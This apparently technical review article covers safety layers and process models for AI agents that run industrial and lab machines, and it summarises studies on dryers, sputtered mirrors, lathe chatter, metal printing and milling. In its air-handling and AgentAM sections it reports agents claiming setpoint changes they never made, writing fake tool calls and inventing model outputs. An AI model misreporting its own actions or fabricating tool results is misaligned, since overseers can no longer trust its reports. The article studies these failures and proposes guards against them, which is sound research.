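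One well-measured case is enough to prove that a recipe can pass a working safety layer and still make a bad mirror, but not to show how often this happens.

### Valid commands and good commands

A little notation helps to explain why better limits would not have prevented the 20% error. Let *c* be a command, or a whole recipe, and let *m* be the machine state. The valid commands form the set

*V*(*m*) = {*c* : *c* passes every check in machine state *m*}.

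Whether a command is good depends on more than that. Let *p* be the process state, such as how wet the granules are or whether there is glass on the holder. Let *θ* stand for the process parameters, the numbers that connect settings to results, such as a deposition rate. Let *y* be the target. The good commands form the set

*G*(*m*, *p*, *θ*, *y*) = {*c* : the result of *c* is within tolerance of *y*}.

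The two sets overlap, but neither contains the other. The agent's first recipe was in *V* but not in *G*. A short run at 85 °C on the granule dryer might dry a batch well, but it is outside *V* because the temperature limit is 80 °C.

Shrinking *V* until it fits inside *G* doesn't work if *G* moves while *V* stays fixed. To pass, a mirror needed a period between 6.64 and 7.06 nm. If the ruthenium layer has its intended thickness of 1.47 nm, the carbon layer has to be between 5.17 and 5.58 nm thick. Depositing that much carbon takes 128 to 139 seconds at the notebook's rate, but 98 to 105 seconds at the rate in the first two mirrors. No opening time is good at both rates, so any fixed range that lets some recipe through will let a bad one through at one of them.

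The proof by Taukoor and colleagues in the previous section concerned missing machine state. Extending it to missing process state is an inference from their result. Suppose two process states, *p*₁ and *p*₂, produce identical readings in the controller, but the same command gives a good result in *p*₁ and a bad one in *p*₂. A check that uses only the command and the machine state must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong in one of them.

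Two runs of the recipe for the fourth mirror, one with glass on the holder and one without, would make such a pair. The first would produce a passing mirror and the second would produce nothing, but the machine's readings would be the same.

In a subtler example from the laboratory's archive, two earlier mirrors made from the same recipe came out differently. One had a nearly uniform period, and the researchers chose it as their reference. In the other, the period shrank by 2.6% from bottom to top, enough to split its reflection peaks in two. The log for this second mirror shows nothing unusual in pressure, gas flow or current. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, but the uniform mirror's log is missing, so nobody can confirm that the readings matched.

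The inference applies only where such pairs exist, and it doesn't predict how common they are. Many process states leave some trace in the machine's readings. For example, wet granules cool the air that passes over them, so a thermometer in the dryer's exhaust could help to distinguish a wet batch from a dry one. With that thermometer, the two batches no longer look identical, so the inference no longer applies to them.

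Process state also differs from the light curtain in the proof by Taukoor and colleagues because it can change while the command is being carried out, which makes the problem harder. The curtain is already blocked or clear when the command arrives, and a sensor can detect which. The drift in the second archive mirror developed during the deposition, so even a complete inspection of the chamber beforehand might not have predicted it.

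Taukoor and colleagues propose an "answerability audit", in which an evaluator lists the information a model receives and asks whether that information determines the correct answer. The same audit works on a safety layer. For the mirror, the safety layer receives the recipe's text, the permissions of the agent's key and the interlock readings, but not the two deposition rates that the period depends on.

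### Why commands leave the good set

Five causes account for the cases so far, though a single failure can have more than one.

Often the material is in a condition that no sensor detects, as with the deep trays in the dryer and the empty holder in the sputtering machine. The same was true of samples that foamed at Genentech, where researchers used the Model Hardware Standard to automate a BCA assay, a routine test of how much protein a sample contains. The setup combined a pipetting robot, a robotic arm and a plate reader, with Claude as the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude needed help to distinguish errors caused by the foam from software bugs, and only a physical correction could reduce the foam errors.

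Foam can disturb such a test. A pipette tip that draws in froth delivers less liquid than the command specified, and bubbles in the sample can scatter the light that the plate reader measures. Anthropic doesn't say which of these happened. In either case, the command to transfer the liquid can be valid and the robot's motors can move exactly as they should. An agent that assumes a software bug will search for a fault in code that works, and may change it unnecessarily. Anthropic describes the episode in one sentence of its own announcement, which isn't enough to tell how often Claude makes this mistake.

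A calibration can also be accurate under the conditions in which it was measured and wrong under others. A rate measured on 1.5 nm layers may not hold for 19.7 nm layers, just as a drying curve measured in shallow trays may not hold for deep ones. The valid range can't be inferred from a value like 0.04711 nm/s alone, so it would help to store the range of conditions next to it.

Drift occurs when a calibration that was once correct goes out of date. Source plates wear, heating elements age and filters clog. The carbon rate in the first two mirrors was 30% above the recorded rate, and the paper does not establish why. Drift and range are hard to separate in the ruthenium results. The ruthenium rate was about 19% below the recorded rate in the thin layers of the first two mirrors, and about a third below it in the thick adhesion layer. The paper describes the adhesion layer as a case of a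 thin-layer rate applied to a thick layer, but it also describes a fall in the ruthenium source's rate. Both may be true. Telling them apart would have required a measured thick film from the time of the original calibration.

Steps that are harmless alone can also interfere with each other. If the dryer starts too hot, the outside of each granule may dry into a crust that traps water inside, and the gentle heating that follows can't remove it. In one of the mirror recipes, one step opened the gas supply and another waited for the gas to reach the pressure needed to start the plasma. The wait ended at the first reading past the target, and the surge of incoming gas produced one, so the recipe moved on although the chamber had never settled at that pressure. The run damaged no film because the holder was empty.

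Finally, the machine may perfectly follow a wrong target or wrong instructions. If someone types 5% for the granules' moisture instead of 2%, a run that hits that target produces a batch that sticks in the press. In the mirror study, the agent's instructions gave the wrong pressure for releasing a valve at the end of a run. The figure came from the emulator, a software imitation of the machine, where it opened the valve fully. On the real machine it left the valve nearly closed, and a person had to release it by hand.

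In a related error, the machine's configuration file had the argon and nitrogen valve labels swapped, so a recipe specifying argon would have opened the nitrogen supply. The safety layer could not detect this, because the recipe was correct according to the file. One of the researchers found the swap while writing instructions for the agent and corrected it before the chamber runs.

Repeating a run helps narrow down the cause. If two specimens from one recipe agree with each other and both miss the target, as the first two mirrors did, the likely cause is a calibration, a target or an interaction that recurs in each run. If they disagree, something changed between the runs or during one of them. Repeat runs use material and machine time, though, and they can't distinguish an outdated rate from one used outside its range.

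### Chatter on a lathe

Turning, the basic operation of a lathe, has the same problem, and a short calculation can show it. The lathe spins a metal bar while a cutting tool moves along it and removes a chip. A controller can enforce a maximum spindle speed and a maximum depth of cut. Within those limits, some combinations of speed and depth leave a smooth surface, while others make the tool vibrate violently, which machinists call chatter. Totis and Sortino (2017), in *Fast and accurate estimation of the unconditional stability threshold in milling*, report that chatter causes unacceptable surface finish and poor dimensional accuracy and can break the tool.

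Chatter arises because the tool cuts a surface that it shaped one revolution earlier. If the tool was vibrating then, it left waves in the metal. Cutting through those waves makes the chip thickness vary, so the cutting force rises and falls and the tool vibrates again. The new vibration dies away or grows depending on how it lines up with the old waves.

Reith and Stépán (2012), in *Optimization of material removal rate for orthogonal cutting with vibration limits*, analyse the simplest version, in which the tool can vibrate in only one way. If *y*(*t*) is the tool's displacement away from the bar and *τ* is the time of one revolution, the chip thickness is

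*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ + *y*(*t* − *τ*) − *y*(*t*),

where *h*₀ is the intended thickness. Three more quantities determine whether a vibration grows:

- The stiffness *k* is the force needed to push the tool tip aside by a given distance.
- The damping ratio *ζ* measures how quickly the tool stops ringing after a knock.
- The cutting coefficient *K* is how much the force rises, per millimetre of depth, for each extra millimetre of chip thickness.

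For a depth of cut *w*, their boundary between stable cutting and chatter is

*Kw*/*k* = [(*q*² − 1)² + 4*ζ*²*q*²] / [2(*q*² − 1)],

where *q* is the frequency of the vibration divided by the tool's natural frequency. The smallest depth on this boundary follows with a little algebra. Writing *x* for *q*² − 1 turns the right-hand side into ½(*x* + 4*ζ*² + 4*ζ*²/*x*). This is smallest when *x* = 2*ζ*, where it equals 2*ζ*(1 + *ζ*). A cut is therefore stable at every spindle speed if its depth is less than

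*w*<sub>min</sub> = 2*kζ*(1 + *ζ*)/*K*.

Suppose the stiffness is 20 N/µm (20,000 N/mm) and the damping ratio is 0.03. Totis and Sortino use a *K* of 800 N/mm² for aluminium in a milling example. With these values, the limit is 2 × 20,000 × 0.03 × 1.03 ÷ 800, or about 1.5 mm. Reith and Stépán give 0.01 to 0.03 as the normal range of damping ratios for machine tools, so 0.03 is generous. With 0.01, the limit drops to 0.5 mm.

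Suppose a lathe's controller allows cuts up to 5 mm deep and speeds up to 4,000 rpm, and an agent requests a 3 mm cut. The command is valid, but only cuts shallower than 1.5 mm are stable at every speed, so whether this one is stable depends on the speed. If the tool's natural frequency is 100 vibrations per second, Reith and Stépán's equations predict chatter at 2,300 rpm and a smooth cut at 2,900 rpm. Slowing down to 1,700 rpm, which might seem cautious, would bring the chatter back.

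Engineers plot these alternating regions as a stability lobe diagram, with spindle speed on the horizontal axis and depth of cut on the vertical axis. *Unified and Efficient Analysis of Machining Chatter and Surface Location Error* (2026) describes the diagram as important information for choosing cutting settings that avoid chatter. A maximum speed and a maximum depth define a rectangle on the diagram. The stable region has a scalloped upper edge, so a rectangle that excludes all chatter can be no taller than the lowest point of that edge within its range of speeds. If the range is wide, these limits also rule out deeper cuts that would have been free of chatter.

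In experiments, cutting changes from smooth to unstable more gradually than the formula suggests. In the turning tests in *Three-Dimensional Dynamic Cutting Model* (2009), a 2 mm cut was stable and left a good surface. Very light waves appeared on the workpiece at 3 mm, the vibration grew distinctly at 4 mm, and the cut was completely unstable at 5 mm. That lathe could make deeper stable cuts than the one in the calculation, which is unsurprising because the limit depends on the tool, machine and metal. Reith and Stépán also leave out several effects that occur on real lathes, including those of slightly oval bars and non-uniform metal.

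The agent could do this calculation before it sends the command, but only if somebody has measured the stiffness and damping of this tool in this holder and knows *K* for this metal. In *Chatter stability of milling in frequency and discrete time domain*, Altintas, Stepan and colleagues (2008) trace the basic rule to earlier work by the engineer Jiří Tlusty: the greatest stable depth is proportional to the dynamic stiffness and inversely proportional to the cutting coefficient. *Chatter Classification in Turning Using Machine Learning and Topological Data Analysis* (2018) treats the coefficient as a random quantity to represent variation in the workpiece material and the temperature. If the coefficient rises from 800 N/mm² in one batch of bars to 1,000 N/mm² in the next, the depth that is stable at every speed falls from about 1.5 mm to 1.2 mm. A 1.4 mm cut that was safe at any speed on the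 old bars can then chatter on the new ones, even though the controller shows the same spindle speed and tool position.

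## Where the process model is kept

An agent can use a lathe's measured stiffness and damping to avoid chatter only if somebody has stored them where the agent will find them. Developers keep such knowledge in four places outside the safety layer. The first is the agent's prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The second is a program that the agent can call for a prediction, either a calculator or a surrogate (a quick formula fitted to the results of slow simulations). The third is a process check that runs on a finished plan before the machine executes it. The fourth is written policy for people to apply.

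On the granule dryer from the first section, the four might look like this:

| Place | Example | Who maintains it | How an error shows | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | A note that deep trays dry slowly | Whoever writes up the plant's experience | The agent chooses badly, with no error message | Nothing |
| Calculator or surrogate | A program that predicts moisture from temperature, time and tray depth | Whoever fitted it to data | A plausible but wrong number | A request for a prediction, but not a command to the machine |
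| Simulator or process check | A simulated batch that has to end near 2% moisture | The engineers who wrote the check | Good plans fail or bad plans pass | A plan, if the machine accepts only plans that pass |
| Written policy | A supervisor approves any load deeper than 3 cm | The people responsible for the process | A batch fails, or somebody questions the rule | Any run, if the person applies the rule |

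The same fact can sit in several of these places, and somebody then has to correct every copy when it changes.

### Text about an air-handling plant

A process model is easiest to add as text. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) puts standard operating procedures into the prompt, so that a user can tell the agent in ordinary language how to respond to a given condition. When the procedures didn't cover a situation, the agent usually issued a command based on common sense, and these commands were not always accurate.

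Joo and Kim measured how much such text helps on a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research in Daejeon. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, as industrial dry rooms require. A desiccant rotor, a slowly turning wheel of moisture-absorbing material, dries the air so that frost would form only at about −40 °C. A smaller stream of air, heated to about 130 °C, drives the moisture back out of the rotor. A chiller and electric heaters set the temperature of the air entering the chamber. Several research groups use the plant every day.

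Operators of this plant know things that its displays don't show. The dew-point sensor inside the chamber reads high, so they ignore it. The relative humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly runs. A status flag can show normal operation while the desiccant unit is going through an abnormal cycle.

Joo and Kim keep this knowledge in what they call an ontology tower. An ontology is a structured description of things and the relations between them, and this one describes a single plant in depth. It has 162 entries joined by 217 links. The entries include 42 measured points and setpoints, 24 notes on operating lessons, automatic logic and limits, 16 quantities calculated from physical formulas, and 34 assumptions. An entry's level in the tower is the number of declared steps between it and a measurement.

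The links help with maintenance. For instance, the plant's formulas assume an atmospheric pressure of 1013 hPa, and that assumption is linked to the four calculated quantities that use it. If someone measures a different pressure, the tower identifies the four quantities to recompute.

In the main test, the agent received about 45,000 characters of prose and structured blocks generated from the same records as the tower, rather than the tower itself. This text left out the 16 calculated quantities and their assumptions, which none of the tasks needed. The study therefore tests the written descriptions and lessons but not the physical formulas.

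### Nine tasks replayed from the plant's records

Joo and Kim built nine tasks from the plant's history. In five, the agent had to interpret readings, such as a humidity point whose label suggests the wrong location. In the other four, it had to diagnose real incidents. Each task had a primary trap, the most plausible wrong conclusion. In one incident, the desiccant rotor had stopped twice outside its schedule. The trap was to blame a fault, but the unit's automatic control had caused both stops.

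Four open-weight models, ranging from 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters, attempted the tasks. They avoided the primary trap in 60.5% of trials when they received only the names, units and quality flags shown on the plant's display, and in 80.2% when the plant text was added. The 95% confidence interval for this gain of about 20 percentage points is wide, from 3 to 38, because there were only nine tasks and they differed a great deal. Replacing raw controller addresses and integers with names and units had already raised the rate by 55 points.

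Almost all of the improvement came from tasks whose answer was in the plant text. In three of those tasks, avoidance of the trap rose by 45 to 70 points. In four tasks, the models already avoided the trap without the text. In two diagnosis tasks whose lessons were not in the text, avoidance changed by +13 and −3 points. The text gave the models its writers' knowledge, but there is little sign that it improved their reasoning about anything else.

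Joo and Kim also scored each answer on the share of required findings it contained, and the text raised every model's score by 0.18 to 0.24. The smallest model scored 0.737 with the text, higher than the largest model's 0.672 without it. This is relevant to plants that keep their data on site and can't run a very large model.

The form in which the knowledge arrived also mattered:

| What the agent received besides names and units | Mean score |
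|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.566 |
| Plant documents behind a search tool | 0.597 |
| The tower behind query tools | 0.638 |
| The plant text with its sentences shuffled | 0.685 |
| The whole tower as structured data | 0.717 |
| The plant text in order | 0.777 |

The documents contained more information than the text did, but the models called the search tool in only 21 of 108 trials. The largest model used the query tools in every trial and scored 0.911, slightly above its 0.891 with the text. Another model used them in 2 of 27 trials and gained almost nothing.

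A language model graded all the answers, and a second model largely agreed with it about the traps. But the human check covered only seven trials, and its agreement with the two models fell just short of the threshold Joo and Kim had set in advance.

### Lessons left in the journal

Operators record incidents in a journal, and an agent with access to it could learn from every past failure. But when the journal and other documents were available through a search tool, the models called the tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, and two of the four models never called it.

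A further experiment of 144 trials supplied the same lessons as a note in the plant text, as the journal record pasted into the prompt, or as a record left in the searchable journal. In one incident, the desiccant unit oscillated and the remedy was to switch it from automatic to manual mode. The models earned full marks for naming the remedy when the lesson was a note in the text, but 41% when it was only in the searchable journal. In another incident, a humidity reading stuck at 0% had triggered a chain of shutdowns. Between the same two conditions, the marks for finding that cause fell from 100% to 33%. The models still avoided the primary trap, which was the most plausible misreading, in every trial of these two tasks.

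Pasting the record into the prompt worked about as well as a note, but Joo and Kim had chosen the right record beforehand. An agent facing a new fault would have to find the right record in the plant's journal and documents, which total about 1.5 million characters. A person or program has to condense each new lesson and add it to the text.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) says that assembling such plant knowledge is the largest part of the work of deployment in practice, and recommends treating it as work done once for each plant. The journal experiment suggests that the work recurs, because every incident can add a lesson that the agent will otherwise miss. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, the researchers at the sputtering laboratory likewise amended the agent's instructions seven times. Three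 of the amendments added process knowledge that the calibration record lacked, such as a check that both plasmas are burning before any material reaches the glass.

Wrong text is harder to notice than missing text. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026), a study of software agents, points out that written guidance can mislead an agent when its assumptions don't match the task. For example, a note that four hours is enough at 60 °C, written for shallow trays, would mislead an agent working with deep ones. *Notes2Skills* (2026) addresses a related danger, that a scientist's tentative remark may become a firm rule when laboratory notebooks are turned into instructions for agents. Its method preserves how certain the scientist was and links every instruction to the notebook record behind it, so a person who doubts an instruction can at least look up where it came from.

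### Live runs on the plant

Joo and Kim then let agents change setpoints on the running plant. Every command went through a safety layer whose code was the same in every run, and each run allowed changes to only one setpoint. The agent was given its goal but had to work out which setpoint it could change, and within what limits, from the commands the safety layer refused.

In eight runs the agent had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly less dry by raising its dew point into a band from −24 to −21 °C. All eight succeeded 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. In six other runs it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted. Four of these succeeded, after about an hour, bringing the total to 12 of 14. Both failed runs began with the chamber warmer than usual after daytime experiments, so they don't show whether the target was achievable.

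The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received:

- Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow.
- Nine would have exceeded the cumulative limit on changes.
- One exceeded the permitted step size.

Eleven of the fifteen refused commands concerned the chilled-water temperature, which, according to the plant's process knowledge, should be adjusted together with the supply-air temperature. These commands followed sound process advice, but the layer refused them because the experiment had restricted the run to another setpoint. The refusals are good evidence that the layer enforced its list, but they don't show that the commands would have harmed the plant or the air. They also illustrate Joo and Kim's observation that an agent tries every setpoint its knowledge connects to the goal, so a better-informed agent may run into more limits.

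In the temperature task, each degree added to the supply air warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and the chamber takes hours to respond fully. The cumulative limit of 3 degrees therefore allows the chamber to warm by about half a degree, which is enough to enter the band but probably not to reach its middle. In one run, the agent used up the limit and kept requesting more until five refusals in a row ended the run.

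In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In the worst case, a temperature run, it sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with a value supposedly read back from the controller. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. The safety layer's log had the correct record. Knowing the plant doesn't prevent this error, because an agent can know how the chilled water affects the chamber and still be wrong about what it has just done.

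### The process window in metal printing

An agent can learn from text that deep trays dry slowly, but it needs a number to choose a drying time. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) supplies numbers through tools for laser powder bed fusion, a kind of metal 3D printing. The machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, a laser melts tracks through it, and then the machine adds the next layer. The engineer chooses the laser's power and its speed across the powder, and the tools predict the result for one grade of stainless steel.

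The process window is the set of power and speed combinations that avoid known defects. High power at low speed melts a deep, narrow pool, and the cavity of metal vapour inside it can leave pores, a defect called keyhole porosity. With low power at high speed, the pool may be too shallow to bond the new layer to the one below, which is lack of fusion. A long, thin pool can break up into beads, which is balling. AgentAM predicts the pool's depth *D*, width *W* and length *L*, and applies these tests in order:

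1. If *D*/*W* is more than 1.25, the setting is in the keyhole region.
2. Otherwise, if *D* is less than 137 µm, the thickness of the powder layer, the result is lack of fusion.
3. Otherwise, if *L*/*W* is between 2.35 and 3.7, the result is balling.
4. Any remaining setting is classed as good.

| Power (W) | Speed (mm/s) | Depth (µm) | Width (µm) | Length (µm) | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
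| 400 | 300 | 442 | 251 | 266 | Keyhole |
| 320 | 630 | 215 | 204 | 418 | Good |
| 300 | 800 | 143 | 179 | 493 | Balling |
| 300 | 1,200 | 92 | 164 | 612 | Lack of fusion |

As with chatter, separate limits on power and speed can't mark out the good region, because it is a diagonal band. At 300 W, a scan found good settings only between about 430 and 690 mm/s.

Simulating the molten metal for one track takes hours, which is too slow for an agent comparing hundreds of settings. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani therefore fitted polynomials to 279 simulated tracks and used the polynomials as surrogates. A new alloy or machine needs new simulations, but 40 to 50 well-spread simulations reproduced the existing map almost as accurately as the full set.

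On tracks held out from the fitting, the surrogates put 93.4% in the same class as the full simulation. Both were labelled with the same thresholds, so an error in the thresholds would not show up in this figure. The keyhole threshold of 1.25 comes from tests on a nickel alloy, and nobody has established the right value for this steel. Moving it from 1.0 to 1.5 expands the good region from 6% to 29% of the modelled range, while agreement with the simulation stays above 90%. Most of the recommended window could therefore be wrong without lowering the accuracy score. Checking the window requires printed tracks, and the study includes none.

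The tools search the window for settings that produce little spatter, droplets of metal that land on the powder and cause defects in later layers. Spatter tends to fall as the energy falls, so the search moves towards lack of fusion. In 12 of 17 searches, the best setting produced a pool less than 10 µm deeper than the threshold. One of these settings, 160 W at 349 mm/s, exceeded the threshold by 6.7 µm. A second search tool, which requires a margin from every threshold, changed this setting to 184 W and 411 mm/s, which increased the depth margin to 15.3 µm and spatter by 40%. Across the searches, the median estimated chance of staying in the good region rose from 0.72 to 0.91 when the researchers allowed for small drifts in the machine and for the surrogates' errors.

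### The agent with and without its tools

To test whether an agent uses the tools correctly, Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani wrote 145 prompts and ran each five times with Claude Opus 4.5, for 725 runs. They computed the correct answers by calling the tools directly, so the scores measure the agent's performance, not the surrogates' accuracy. In prompts that tested whether it understood the requested settings, the agent passed the intended power and speed to the tools in 320 of 325 runs. In the 65 runs that asked for the best setting under constraints that could be met, the agent's recommendation always met every constraint and typically had 1% more spatter than the best setting found by exhaustive search.

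The tools return an error for any alloy other than the one they model. If a power or speed lies outside the simulated range, they substitute the nearest value inside it and flag the change. The agent told the user about the substitution in all 50 such runs, but in eight of them it also made up a false range for the model. The tool's output had not included the true range. When the researchers added it and repeated the same prompts, the agent stopped making up ranges.

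These refusals protect the surrogate from misuse, but they can't stop a print, because AgentAM recommends settings and is not connected to a printer. Even on a connected machine, an agent could skip the prediction, or get one and then send different settings.

The researchers also repeated all 725 runs with the tools removed and the instructions unchanged. In 80% of the runs, the AI wrote out a fake tool call. It usually stopped there, but in 17.5% of all runs it also invented a result and presented it as the process model's output. The instructions had told it to use tools for every quantitative answer, which probably encouraged the fake calls. They disappeared with a neutral instruction, but 90% of the answers to requests for predictions still contained numbers or verdicts that did not come from a process model. When explicitly instructed to admit that no process model was available, the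 AI did so in 80% of answers, but most of those still offered estimates.

If the connection to the tool server fails, the agent loses the process model but may keep producing figures that look like the model's output. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani propose a guard in the client software that blocks an answer containing a fake tool call or certain model-style values when no tool has returned a usable result. On recorded answers, it caught every fake tool call and blocked none of 29 legitimate answers. Under the neutral instruction, even an expanded version caught only 62% of the unsupported answers.

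### Cutting data and simulated cuts

In AgentAM, the agent decides when to consult the process model. *MillBill* (2026) uses one by default. Software calculates a complete machining plan, and a language model then revises it. The system plans milling, in which a rotating cutter removes metal from a block. It turns a digital model of the part into G-code, the line-by-line programs that machine tools run.

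The calculation starts with the cutting speed *v*<sub>c</sub>, the speed at which the cutter's edge moves through the metal, taken from a table for that metal and tool. For a cutter of diameter *D* in millimetres and a cutting speed in metres per minute, the spindle speed in revolutions per minute is

*n* = 1000*v*<sub>c</sub>/(π*D*).

If the table gave 300 m/min, a 6 mm cutter would need about 15,900 rpm. The machine in the study has a maximum of 12,000 rpm, so the software limits the speed to that.

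The force comes from a formula that the engineer Otto Kienzle published in 1952. Thin chips take more force per square millimetre to cut than thick ones:

*k*<sub>c</sub> = *k*<sub>c1.1</sub> *h*<sup>−*m*</sup>,

where *h* is the average chip thickness in millimetres and *k*<sub>c1.1</sub> and *m* are constants for the metal. The power in kilowatts is then

*P* = *a*<sub>p</sub> *a*<sub>e</sub> *v*<sub>f</sub> *k*<sub>c</sub>/(60 × 10⁶),

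with the depth *a*<sub>p</sub> and width *a*<sub>e</sub> of the cut in millimetres and the feed *v*<sub>f</sub>, the speed at which the cutter advances, in millimetres per minute. Suppose *k*<sub>c1.1</sub> is 1,800 N/mm², *m* is 0.25 and the chips are 0.1 mm thick. The cutting force is then about 3,200 N for each square millimetre of chip. A cut 5 mm deep and 10 mm wide at 1,000 mm/min needs about 2.7 kW. If the power exceeds what the spindle can deliver, the software reduces the depth.

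The spindle in the study is rated at 11 kW, enough power to make this cut about four times deeper. But the formula doesn't include the tool's stiffness or damping, so it can't predict the chatter described in the previous section.

After the calculation, the language model may choose another cutter from the library and change the speed, feed and depth. Software then clamps the new speed and feed to the machine's limits. This ensures that the machine can reach them, but not that they suit the metal, as the calculated values do. With a feed limit of 10,000 mm/min, the clamp would accept 5,000 mm/min for a cut that the calculation had set at 1,000.

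A geometric simulation then removes material along every path and compares the remaining surface with the design. It reports where the cutter left metal behind or cut into the part, and the language model can revise the plan up to twice. In one example, the first plan cut 7.5% of the surface too deep. The model dropped a deburring step, meant to smooth sharp edges, and the second plan left 99.9% of the surface within the 0.1 mm tolerance.

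*MillBill* compares several systems on 100 parts, scored by the share of the surface within tolerance after simulated machining:

| System | Within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| MillBill with the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% |
| MillBill's calculated plan with no language model | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own geometry code | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own geometry code | 7.9% |

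The untouched blocks would have scored about 10%, so the parts Qwen3.8-27B made alone scored lower than uncut metal. Most of MillBill's success comes from the conventional software, and the language model adds 0.4 points. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is uneven because MillBill revised its plans using the same simulator that scored them, while Astra received no feedback from the simulator. With a single attempt, MillBill reached 95.6%. At a tolerance of 0.05 mm, Astra was slightly ahead.

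The simulation doesn't include vibration, bending of the tool or wear, and the study cut no metal. MillBill also uses the simulation only to rank plans, not to reject them. It keeps the best of up to three attempts and issues a program for every part, including one that still had excess material on about a third of its surface. To use the simulation as a check, a workshop would have to add a passing score and withhold programs that miss it. Some checks go beyond geometry and test how the process will respond over time, as *From Detection to Action* (2026) does for an agent's recovery plans in process plants.

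### Screening a print file for faulty settings

*LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) checks a finished program without running a simulation. It screens G-code for desktop 3D printers that melt a plastic filament and lay it down in lines. A well-formed file can still set a temperature that warps the part or a flow rate that delivers too little plastic.

The system first uses a language model to extract settings from the G-code, such as temperatures, flow, cooling and layer height. Another language model reads the manuals for the printer and plastic and lists the recommended range for each setting. Ordinary code then calculates how far each setting falls outside its range and divides that by the width of the range. If the manual recommends 200 to 220 °C and the file sets 250 °C, the deviation is 30 °C, or 1.5 times the width. A final language model reads the results together with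 the G-code and predicts whether the part will be good or have one of four defects: too little plastic, too much plastic, warping, or stringing, in which thin threads of plastic trail across gaps.

The last step uses a language model because a deviation doesn't always cause a defect. The test set includes good parts printed with settings outside the recommended ranges, and parts where two unusual settings together cause an unexpected defect.

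The researchers printed 200 parts on two printers in two plastics, 40 in each of the five categories, and inspected every part by eye. The best version of the system classified 87.5% correctly. A single language model that read the G-code directly, with a carefully written prompt, classified 59.5% correctly. Eslaminia and colleagues attribute the improvement to dividing the task into steps. However, the single model had no access to the manuals, so part of the gain may come from the manuals' recommended ranges. Early tests showed that ranges recalled by language models can differ from those in the manuals.

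Because the labels come from real parts, this is stronger evidence about the material than the simulated scores of AgentAM and MillBill. However, the researchers induced the defects deliberately, and accidental defects may be less distinct.

Most of the errors were false alarms on good parts. In a smaller trial of 40 files, the best versions recognized only four of the eight good ones. Eight files are too few for a reliable rate, but false alarms would matter more in a working print shop, where most files are presumably good, than in the test, where four-fifths of the parts were defective. If 95 of every 100 files were good and half of those raised an alarm, an operator would review about 47 good files to catch five bad ones, and might soon stop reading the warnings.

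The system labels a file and gives reasons for the label. It doesn't correct the settings, and it blocks a print only if someone connects it to the printer to do so.

### Policy that people apply

Some process rules exist only on paper, such as the sputtering laboratory's requirement that a person authorize every new pair of materials. The people responsible for the process can change such a rule in a minute without changing any software, but errors in the rule are slow to appear. If the dryer's 3 cm limit on tray depth was set for a weaker fan, it may delay good batches for years before anyone asks where it came from.

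A person can refuse a run for reasons that no programmer anticipated, and can check things that no sensor measures. For example, a supervisor standing at the dryer can see how full the trays are. If the supervisor instead approves the run from an office, where the screen shows only the air temperature and the door flag, they have no more information about the granules than the safety layer does.

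If the policy is pasted into the agent's prompt, the agent has to apply it, and the motor tests by Tripathi and colleagues showed that agents don't reliably follow even simple written limits. A rule about tray depth would be harder to follow, because the agent would first have to find out how deep the trays are.

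## Should the safety layer contain a process model?

The dryer's safety layer could reject a four-hour run on deep trays, just as it rejects a setpoint of 90 °C, if it contained the moisture calculator and had a sensor for tray depth. The systems described so far mostly keep such process knowledge outside the safety layer. There are four main arguments for keeping it outside, some with better evidence than others.

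### Four arguments for keeping them apart

A safety layer has to be simple enough that someone can show it works. The dryer's range check has two limits, and an engineer can test it just inside and just outside each one. A drying simulator's output depends on initial moisture, tray depth, air speed, temperature and time. Testing every combination of only 100 values of each would take 10 billion runs, or more than 300 years at one run a second, so engineers test a sample and assume the rest behave similarly. The trapped-ion filter by Wang and colleagues has a similar problem, because its simulator follows only one of the paths a branching script could take. These examples support the claim that complex checks are harder to verify, but engineers still have to judge how much complexity is too much.

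The best-supported claim is that process models are uncertain and change often. On the sputtering machine, carbon arrived 30% faster than the recorded rate. In machining, Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* that even a small change to the machine, tool, material or fixture can invalidate calibrated settings. If the safety layer contained such numbers, every correction would change a safety system, and somebody would have to review and test it again. However, some process knowledge hardly changes, such as a solvent's boiling point at a given pressure. The argument is therefore a reason to keep the carbon rate out of the safety layer, but not necessarily the boiling point.

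An error shared by the planner and the checker defeats both of them. The chance that a bad command runs is

P(the plan is bad) × P(the check passes it, given that the plan is bad).

If 5% of plans are bad and the check misses a tenth of those, 0.5% of plans run and fail. But if every bad plan comes from a wrong number that the check also uses, the check misses nearly all of them, and almost 5% of plans run and fail. A check that used the recorded carbon rate would have passed the first mirror recipe, because it would have predicted exactly the intended thickness. Zhu and Cai likewise list correlated failure among the drawbacks of dividing work between several agents. They want verification to do more than ask the same model whether it succeeded.

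The argument is sound, but it counts against any check that uses the planner's model, inside or outside the safety layer. Putting the model inside the safety layer adds another danger, because people may relax a fixed limit that the model seems to make unnecessary. For example, an engineer might raise the dryer's ceiling from 80 to 100 °C because the model predicts that damp granules will stay cool. If the model is wrong, the granules could overheat with neither the model-based check nor the old ceiling to prevent it.

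Finally, a layer that also refuses commands for poor quality may lead people to bypass it. If most refusals concern a batch that might come out slightly damp, an operator in a hurry has a reason to find a workaround, which may also bypass the temperature ceiling. This argument rests mostly on engineering judgment about how people behave. Wang and colleagues provide some indirect support, since they left open a known route around their filter because closing it would have slowed the agent. However, their filter protects hardware and doesn't refuse jobs for quality.

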